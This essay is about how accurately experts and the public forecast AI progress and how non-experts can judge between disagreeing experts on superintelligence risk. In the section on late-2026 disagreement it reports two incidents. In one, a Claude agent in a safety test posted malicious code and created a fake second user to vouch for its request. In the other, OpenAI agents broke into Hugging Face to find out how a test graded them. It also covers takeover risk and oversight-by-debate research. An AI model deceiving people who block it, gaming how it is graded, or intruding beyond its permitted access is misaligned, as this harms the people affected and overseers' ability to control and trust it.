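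On most questions, the public expected less progress in AI than the experts did. The median expert thought the best FrontierMath score would reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public thought 50%. AI reached 94% in September 2026, so both medians were too low, though the experts' was closer. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. If forecasting AI depended mainly on technical knowledge, the computer scientists' forecasts should have differed from the economists'.

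The panel's groups differ in their forecasts of METR's time horizon. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the horizon at 80% success would be at the end of the year, and when it would reach 8 hours. The last column below is calculated from the two medians, assuming the horizon reaches 8 hours in the middle of the stated year.

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Doubling time this implies after 2026 |
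|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 34 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 89 months |

Getting from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings. At the measured rate of one doubling every 4 to 7 months, that would happen during 2027. The three groups nearly agreed about the rest of 2026 but disagreed about how sharply progress would slow afterwards, and the public expected it almost to stop. The two medians may come from different people, so it is possible that nobody holds exactly these views. But a member of the public who gave both median answers would need a reason to expect such a sudden slowdown.

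Three days before the survey closed, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview had already passed the public's forecast for the end of 2026.

The groups also differed in how much they changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panel members rated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. Among those who answered both times, the average expected rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. AI was exceeding most forecasts during those nine months, so it seems more likely that the public hadn't noticed or didn't think it mattered than that they had sensibly ignored excited headlines.

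Less accurate forecasters among the public don't seem to have skewed the group's forecasts about AI much. Murphy and colleagues took the people whose accuracy they knew from other studies and compared each person's earlier record with their forecasts about AI. The correlations ranged from −0.2 to 0.27 depending on the question, and even the highest accounts for only about 7% of the variation between people. The better forecasters expected slightly less from AI in drug discovery, self-driving taxis and mathematics, and slightly more investment and more use of AI companions.

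Members of the public with good forecasting records did not share a view of AI that set them apart from everyone else. On whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, people with worse records were slightly more likely to expect fast progress, which is what happened.

### The people who expected more

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He judged company leaders a little too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

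Todd includes his own mistakes. As a member of LEAP in August 2025, he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI had passed that score by the end of 2025. He also expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but the score was already 53% by the end of 2025. He explains that AI began improving faster in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge, but his forecasts were too low because the faster rate continued.

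This review is limited evidence because Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and he had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. Most of the forecasts concern test scores and company revenue. Most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. The review also covers a single 18-month period of unusually fast progress, in which anyone with high expectations would have done well.

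Todd rates the scenario "AI 2027" as one of the most accurate forecasts reviewed, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, had earlier given a lower figure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they compared each numerical prediction with what had happened by the end of 2025 and put the overall pace at about 65%, which they raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's jump from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking up most of 2027.

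Some of the predictions behind that average were too high and others too low. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, when it was 74.5%. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was earning about $20 billion. For September 2026 it predicted $38 billion, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combine them. In February they got 65% by averaging over categories, but averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. However, they wrote the predictions down in advance and published the spreadsheet, so anyone can redo the grading.

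They have also kept changing their forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's progress, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down. Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself, but a long run of revisions in one direction would mean that the forecasts were lagging behind the evidence, because a good forecaster shouldn't be able to guess which way the next revision will go. Two revisions in the same direction are too few to show whether this is happening.

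Forecasters can overestimate technology as well as underestimate it. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasts on four platforms, which were accurate on average. According to בליזובסקי (2026), in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*, forecasts on the platforms gave too high a probability to technological events and military conflicts. So raising every AI forecast a bit because the last few were too low isn't a safe rule.

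### What the wording of a question can do

A more basic problem with the largest surveys of AI researchers is that small changes in a question produce very different answers. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads, shows this most clearly because its organisers randomly assigned researchers different wordings.

The two dates from the 2023 survey, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for every occupation, are for almost the same event, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. Yet it was more than sixty years later in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

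Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions got such different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science, and the question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Thinking about a surgeon's job in particular may make it seem harder to automate. A journalist could cite the same survey to report that experts expect human-level AI in 24 years or in 93.

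Forecasts also depend on how researchers are asked to answer. Some had to name the year by which an event had a 50% chance of happening, while others had to give its probability by certain years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts also have to use judgement when they turn each researcher's few answers into a full curve and then combine the curves. For example, if three people expect something in 2030, 2050 and 2140, the median is 2050 and the average is 2073.

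In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition required AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the forecast that assumes arrival this century reaches 62.5% (50/80), which the experts' other answers put at roughly 2057.

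A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* found a worse error. The panel's organisers had reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but they had asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was sure that rapid progress wouldn't happen would still answer 23% if they expected that share of the panel to think it had.

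### The 5% chance of extinction

The most quoted number from the researcher survey is a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This estimate also depends on how the question is worded. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in 2023 received one of three versions.

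| What would cause the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second number should be lower than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, but it is twice as high. No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw more than one version of the question, but the group as a whole rated extinction from loss of control as more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. The difference in opinion may be smaller than it looks. People like round numbers, and if many of them choose 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The averages are much higher than the medians because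 a minority gave very high figures.

Laypeople's answers can shift far more. In another study, which Grace and colleagues cite as an extreme case, college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. They gave the very low estimates after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. Such different numbers can't both reflect a settled opinion, so most of the graduates probably had no number in mind until they were asked.

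The 5% figure is therefore poor evidence that the danger is 5% rather than 1% or 20%. It is better evidence that the people who build AI systems don't dismiss the danger, since every version of the question produced a median of at least 5%. Even this conclusion is uncertain, because only 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply.

### Thirty years early

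The same researchers also forecast when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Unlike a forecast of extinction, this one can be scored. In 2023 their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving one by 2050. The survey went to a new sample in December 2024, and Todd reports a median of about 2054 from more than a thousand researchers. That is slightly later, although the two figures may not have been calculated in exactly the same way.

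AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 and proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later. The researchers had expected to wait about thirty years, but it took less than two.

Other groups did little better. LEAP's median expert had put the chance of AI solving or substantially helping with such a problem at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Todd himself had said 7% by the end of 2027. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

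By October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems besides the famous one, so the forecasters were wrong about its general level of ability. If it had solved only the famous problem, by luck, their forecasts would have been defensible, because events with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten and a median of 2054 leaves plenty of room for earlier dates. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict anything like this progress, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's success is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because many famous people make bold predictions and someone was likely to get this one right.

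### When experience makes a good judge

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts. Klein had studied firefighters, whose quick judgements were often excellent, while Kahneman had studied people such as stock pickers, whose confident judgements were often close to worthless. In 2009 they jointly concluded that an expert's intuition becomes reliable only when similar signs usually lead to similar results and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence does not indicate whether either condition holds.

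This fits the records quite well. Forecasting a benchmark a year ahead comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, since scores tend to follow a curve and new ones appear every few weeks. Todd found that his forecasts improved once he had seen his early mistakes. Revenue figures also arrive quickly, but growth of two or three times a year proved an unreliable pattern. For the Millennium Prize problems, forecasters had almost no earlier cases to learn from, because mathematicians had solved only one of the seven since 2000. The deadline for Simon's twenty-year forecast did not arrive until 1985.

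Machine-learning researchers find out within days or weeks whether a training method works, so their instincts about that probably deserve a lot of weight. Their work gives them no feedback on how well they can predict the dates of inventions decades ahead. An outsider can reasonably accept a researcher's view that a certain design won't train properly, but give much less weight to the same person's forecast for 2047.

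The two conditions apply to intuition, but forecasters can also calculate. Extending a trend requires no feel for the subject, which may be why simple extrapolation did about as well as the experts in the tournament. But someone still has to choose which trend to extend and judge whether it will last. If AI begins to do the research, the past rate of progress may stop being a guide, so the environment is likely to be least regular when superintelligence is close.

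### What a good year of forecasts is worth

The 2022 tournament was partly a test of whether people could choose a view of superintelligence by following the forecasters with the best recent scores, and this approach failed. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risks. The most and least accurate forecasters held much the same range of views about whether humanity would survive the century.

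The survey that Epoch AI scored had a similar result. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Suppose one forecaster expects superintelligence in 2030 and another in 2070, and both expect a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of the year. The score turns out to be 40.7%. Both predicted it equally well, so by Bayes' rule the odds between their views of superintelligence don't change. Epoch AI mentions one such pair, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. According to Epoch AI, an important part of their disagreement is about how much benchmark scores show about AI's ability to do real work, and another year of scores can't settle that.

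A single year also provides fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. Someone who is generally bullish about AI will do well on every question in a fast year, even without particular skill, and badly on every question in a slow one. Benchmark forecasts also don't address whether a superintelligence would seek power or whether governments could restrain it, and most estimates of the danger depend on those questions.

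Short-term results carry some weight when people's expectations differ. If one forecaster had given a 50% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 and another had given 10%, the proofs of 2026 favour the first by five to one. Anyone who expected a long wait because AI couldn't do original mathematics no longer has that reason. They may have other reasons that the proofs don't affect, such as the slow spread of AI through ordinary work.

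Better forecasters may not solve the problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, so a non-expert may soon get a first-rate forecast of next year's election or oil price from a chatbot. He adds that researchers still have to find out how much worse the systems do on other kinds of question. Like the superforecasters, the AI systems earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known soon afterward.

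The next large batch of answers from the tournament is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The result will favour the experts' view by a ratio of nine to one if he has, but will only slightly favour the superforecasters' view, by 99 to 91, if he hasn't.

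## How can a non-expert choose between experts who disagree?

Voters and politicians have to form a view of superintelligence before the tournament's answers come in 2030, while experts contradict each other in public.

### The disagreement in late 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and a president would be as helpless to stop them as one citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

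A few days later, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he gave two more estimates on a podcast: about 10% for an AI takeover within a year, and "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down.

Anyone can check whether these numbers are consistent. A 10% risk in each of three years makes 27% over the three years, because 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. To reach 50%, the risk would have to average about 21% a year. Christiano isn't contradicting himself, because he also said the risk is well above 10% if developers race ahead without precautions, and that much of it lies more than a year away.

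Hinton gave the audience reasons rather than numbers. The journalist Shivaune Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that he thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Training a system to give answers people like doesn't ensure that it has the goals people intended. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on a public site during a British government safety test. When the person who maintained the code got in its way, the agent created a second one that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request.

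The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known critics of this outlook. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than with a separate species. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies this view to the events of that summer, when hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how a test was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan think this was mainly a security failure that known methods would have prevented. They are cautiously optimistic that such methods can keep pace with AI if companies and governments invest enough in them.

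In a separate note from September 2026, Narayanan argues that automating the tasks in AI research needn't cause an intelligence explosion. At many software companies, AI now writes nearly all the code, but they still need engineers and release new versions only moderately faster. He expects the same in AI research, because people will still have to do the parts that nobody can specify as a task.

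| Question | Christiano and Hinton | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How soon might superintelligence come? | Possibly within a year (Christiano) | Nothing so far suggests it is close |
| What do the incidents of 2026 mean? | Training can produce systems that deceive people who get in their way | Companies neglected precautions that they already knew about |
| Can people keep control? | Nobody knows how to | Probably, with enough investment |
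| What should happen now? | Developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft (Christiano) | Companies should be liable for what their agents do and adopt better controls |

The two sides are closer than they used to be. In earlier remarks that O'Reilly published, Narayanan said self-improving AI would also follow the gradual pattern and called for no extraordinary steps such as a pause. He now thinks AI research with no people in the loop could upset the balance of power between people and AI, and that it is a good target for regulation. Someone deciding whether a company should be free to run such research therefore doesn't have to choose between these experts. The choice still matters for judging how soon the danger might come and how well controls will work.

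### What a novice can go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who can't become an expert can be justified in trusting one expert over another. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the rival experts exchange, how many other experts agree with each rival, the rivals' credentials and what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

He thinks track records may be the best of these. Nobody without training could work out in 2000 whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who repeatedly predicts eclipses correctly proves their expertise to people who can't do the calculation.

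Non-experts can't check predictions about superintelligence against a series of events like eclipses, and accuracy on short-range questions has so far been very weak evidence of who is right about the long-term danger. Both sides have also made mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. In a public exchange with Yudkowsky several years ago, Christiano gave AI only about an 8% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did. So non-experts have to rely more on the other four kinds of evidence than they would in astronomy.

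### Following the argument

A novice can sometimes judge an argument directly, by checking whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if only specialists can know whether it is true. The claim that control methods will keep pace with AI is esoteric, but some of the most important steps in this dispute are not.

For example, *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that they move too quickly from the gradual arrival of AI's effects to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. A layperson can see that even if hospitals and law firms take years to adopt a new system, the delay gives no protection against an accident inside the company that is still testing it. Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded a similar point, writing that their original essay paid too little attention to dangers that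 arise during development and testing, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

A layperson can also find a gap in Hinton's argument. He points out that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. But, as with ants and gorillas, none of the less intelligent animals built the more intelligent one, so the scarcity of examples is only weak evidence about AI.

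When non-experts can't assess the premises themselves, Goldman suggests judging how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, smooth replies may just show practice at debating. A better sign is whether an expert deals with the other side's strongest point. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) asserts that nobody has any idea how to build a superintelligence. He also dismisses self-improving AI as an idea that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, but an idea's age is no evidence against it. Narayanan's comparison with software companies is a better reply because it gives a reason why faster work might not lead to much faster progress, and people can check it against what happens next.

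Researchers have tested whether people can pick the right side by watching an argument they couldn't have had themselves. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had two language models read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it. The human judges hadn't read the story and saw only the arguments and some short quotations, which software checked against the text. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive, for example by having each model draft several and use the most convincing one. This made the judges more accurate, apparently because the truth is easier to argue for.

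Later experiments were less encouraging about other kinds of questions. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker AI models as the judges. Debate helped these judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, it was sometimes no better than letting the judge answer alone. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many already had firm opinions. People judged the claims more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing a single adviser. Debate helped even people who distrusted mainstream science, though it helped them less.

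These results are encouraging for a layperson who wants to know whether an expert has misdescribed a safety test or misquoted a survey, because the opposing expert can produce the original. They help less with forecasts, since no text contains the right answer about superintelligence. Also, Khan's debaters had both read the same story, whereas an Anthropic researcher debating a professor has seen unreleased models that the professor hasn't.

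### When agreement counts

People who can't follow the arguments often count heads instead. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out when a second expert's agreement adds anything. If experts X and Y both believe a claim, a listener should multiply the odds on it by

When two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim, the strength of the evidence their beliefs provide for it is the product of two ratios: [P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | true) / P(Y agrees with X | false)]. If Y is equally likely to agree with X whether the claim is true or false, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

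The first fraction is the value of X's opinion, and the second is what Y adds to it. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. This can happen even if Y doesn't simply follow X. If Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y still adds nothing.

Suppose a layperson starts with a 10% probability that AI poses a serious danger, or odds of 1 to 9. An expert then raises the alarm, which this expert would do 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The odds therefore triple to 3 to 9, or 25%. If a second, equally reliable expert agrees, how much the odds should change again depends on how that expert came to agree.

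| How the second expert came to agree | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated what the first one said | 1 | 25% |
| Checked part of the first one's reasoning | 1.5 | 33% |
| Reached the same view by a separate route | 3 | 50% |

The middle figure of 1.5 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure exactly how independent two experts are. But the top row holds for any number of people. A thousand signatures on an open letter would leave the probability at 25% if every signatory trusted the same person.

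Goldman describes two ways the second expert can be independent of the first. The two experts may have separate evidence, like witnesses who saw the same accident from different windows. Or the second expert may have listened to the first's reasons, thought of objections the first had missed, and found that the reasons still held.

Hinton and Christiano's agreement on stage is weak evidence by itself. The lectures exist to bring leading AI safety researchers to the public, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, so the audience was unlikely to hear from a sceptic. How the two men reached their views is more informative. Hinton spent his career assuming that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as having long believed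 that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. A warning is no evidence if the person would have given it whatever happened, but both men have moved away from more comfortable views.

Even so, these experts aren't fully independent. Christiano attributes his change of mind partly to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Many other people cite the same finding, so if METR is wrong, they are all making the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor write their main essays jointly, so a layperson should count them as little more than one expert.

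Experts' silence, like their agreement, can reflect social pressure rather than independent judgment. Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that for most of his time in the field human extinction from AI was a taboo topic, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. If he is right, the small number of researchers who expressed concern in those years was poor evidence that there was nothing to worry about. There could now be the opposite pressure in organisations that work to reduce the danger, where someone who stopped believing in it might have to find another job.

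### Expertise in what?

A non-expert can't rule out any of these people on credentials. Hinton has a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, Christiano helped develop one of the main methods for training AI models, and Narayanan is a professor at Princeton.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a fuller set of tests in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She thinks anyone with an ordinary education and an internet connection can apply them. The first is expertise, which she ranks from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to the leading researchers in the field in question. The second is honesty, which an expert may fail by hiding a conflict of interest or misrepresenting opponents. The third is responsibility, which requires experts to submit their work to others in the field and stop repeating claims that others have refuted.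 The layperson then looks for a consensus among the experts who pass.

Anderson's main example was climate change, where active researchers overwhelmingly agree about the cause. Her tests would eliminate plenty of people who make confident claims online about superintelligence, but they would not eliminate either of the main camps, so a non-expert would still find no consensus. Kapoor and Narayanan do well on responsibility because they published a list of what they had got wrong. Christiano does well on honesty because he admits that few people share his view that developers should stop improving their algorithms.

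Her ranking also depends on people knowing which field the question belongs to. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI professionals shows why that is hard to know. Only 21% knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though 47% knew the alignment problem that well. Field found two clusters of opinion, one that AI is a tool its owners could always turn off, and the other that it is an agent that might develop drives of its own.

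Respondents who knew the safety literature tended towards the second cluster. For example, some knew the term "scalable oversight" well, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of these respondents, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others, though the 15% is only about four people. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between respondents.

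One result counts slightly against Field's view that unfamiliarity with AI safety makes people less concerned. He had each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and their opinions barely changed whichever they read. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. But a few pages may be too little to change anyone's mind. Most respondents weren't dismissive, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

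Goldman distinguishes the primary questions in a field, which its researchers want to answer, from the secondary questions, which are about what evidence exists and what leading researchers make of it. Whether a superintelligence would seize control is a primary question. A full expert knows a great deal about both kinds, but someone who knows only about the secondary questions can still be an expert in a weaker sense. Nobody has yet shown that they know the answers to the primary questions about superintelligence, so a layperson can't confirm that anyone is a full expert on it. Credentials can establish that a person knows the evidence, or a particular part of it.

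Advice to "trust the experts" can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Pew Research Center (2025) found that AI experts were far more positive than the US public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs. This need not contradict Hinton, since someone can expect AI to be good for most workers for ten years and still fear what comes after.

### Inside knowledge and money

*The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) compares the views of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

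Since they agree about the present, their disagreement must come from what they expect to happen next. Anthropic's staff may know better because they work with models that the public hasn't seen and watch how fast new ones improve. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic. Employees who own shares in the company have a financial stake in the answer, and everyone there works with people who think the same.

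Under Goldman's formula, the 91% is strong evidence if inside knowledge explains the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. If selection explains the whole gap, the 91% is no evidence, because the staff would have given much the same answers whether or not such a discovery was on its way. A single comparison of staff with the public can't separate these two explanations. It would help to know what the employees believed before they joined, whether those who work with the newest models expect more than the accountants do, and whether people who have left and sold their shares still agree.

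Other evidence suggests that inside knowledge explains at least part of the gap. METR's staff, who don't work for Anthropic, also concluded that its progress had sped up a great deal, though the public can't see most of what persuaded them. Anthropic carried out the survey in August, before AI solved two Millennium Prize problems. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but those proofs make the expectation of Anthropic's staff look more reasonable than it would have to most people at the time.

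Money can distort even honest judgement. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A non-expert therefore has reason to give little weight to a favourable report from a sponsor whose reports are almost always favourable, but a lot to an unfavourable one.

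With AI, it is harder to tell which claims financial interest encourages. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders promote the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. That idea flatters them. It can also be profitable, because a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is, gains if investors believe its product will be immensely powerful. The company gains much less if investors also believe the product might kill them, or if governments believe this and restrict the company. Financial interest is therefore a good reason to discount a company's predictions of rapid progress, but a weaker reason to discount its employees' warnings.

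Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, though he stresses that he speaks as a private citizen. His call for developers to stop improving their algorithms would cost OpenAI money, so loyalty to the company doesn't explain it. He has, however, spent much of his career on AI safety, and that work matters more if the danger is real. Hinton isn't entirely disinterested either, since a gift from the Good Ventures foundation supports his public work on the subject, according to the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?*

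The critics have interests too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that their original essay quickly became the most influential work either had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and planned to publish a book about it in 2027. If AI turns out to be nothing like a normal technology, that book will look wrong. Their stake is probably much smaller than that of an employee with a fortune in shares, but people can find a public reputation as hard to give up as money.

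Goldman's rule is to prefer the unbiased expert when only one of the two has a motive to mislead. The rule doesn't settle a dispute in which everyone has some motive. In that case, a motive is a reason to check a claim more carefully, but not proof that the claim is false.

Many people choose to trust experts who don't work for AI companies. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that, of 51,993 Americans Anthropic surveyed in late 2025, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology and 43% trusted independent experts. But independent experts mostly see what the companies choose to show them. A non-expert who wants experts with both access and independence has to look for people who were allowed inside a company, took no payment, and said publicly what the company had held back.

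### Fields where it takes an expert to recognise one

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes fields where anyone can test an expert from those where only someone with good judgement can recognise it in others. A person who knows nothing about engines can tell a good mechanic from a bad one by whether the car starts. Ethics and the appreciation of art have no such test, and Nguyen calls fields like these cognitive islands. People with poor judgement on an island will choose poor advisers, learn from them, and then choose even worse ones. Because they can do all this sincerely and carefully, he thinks their judgement can keep getting worse.

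Non-experts can check some of what experts say about superintelligence. They can see whether a program works, whether a proof checker accepts a proof, and whether a forecast for next December turns out right. The question of what a superintelligence would want is much closer to what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a subject in which people need expertise to recognize an expert, at least until someone builds systems similar enough to test. How much risk people should accept for its benefits is a moral question, and so a clear example of a cognitive island.

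A layperson who finds talk of extinction silly will tend to think that sceptics sound sensible, read more of them, and find the talk sillier still. Someone who finds it frightening can just as easily become more frightened by reading the experts who warn of it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that two worldviews can contradict each other even though each seems obviously true to the people who hold it. They were surprised when interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, and asked how good people's evidence could have been if one product changed their view of where AI was heading. The question is easier to trust because it was awkward for their own new supporters.

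A non-expert can limit the damage by asking which opponents each side respects. An expert has little reason to flatter a rival, so praise from the other camp is unlikely to come from shared taste alone. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, leans towards scepticism but thinks there are persuasive arguments for imminent superintelligence, and admits he knows of no knockdown argument against it. He thinks the best objections dispute how fast and how far AI will advance, but not the direction. Kapoor and Narayanan credit the safety community with keeping pressure on AI companies. A layperson who reads only the people both camps take seriously will miss some good ideas, but will also avoid most of the bad experts Nguyen worries about.

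### What happened when the two sides worked together

If the experts disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 and published the results the next year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 22 people, half of them AI experts concerned about the danger and the rest sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. They spent about two months reading, discussing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds.

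The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Yet both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work by 2100. Their estimates were also much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction. The sceptics put that probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

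So these sceptics expected slower change, with more time for society to respond, but they didn't think superhuman AI was impossible. Williams and Narayanan disagree with Christiano on roughly the same point.

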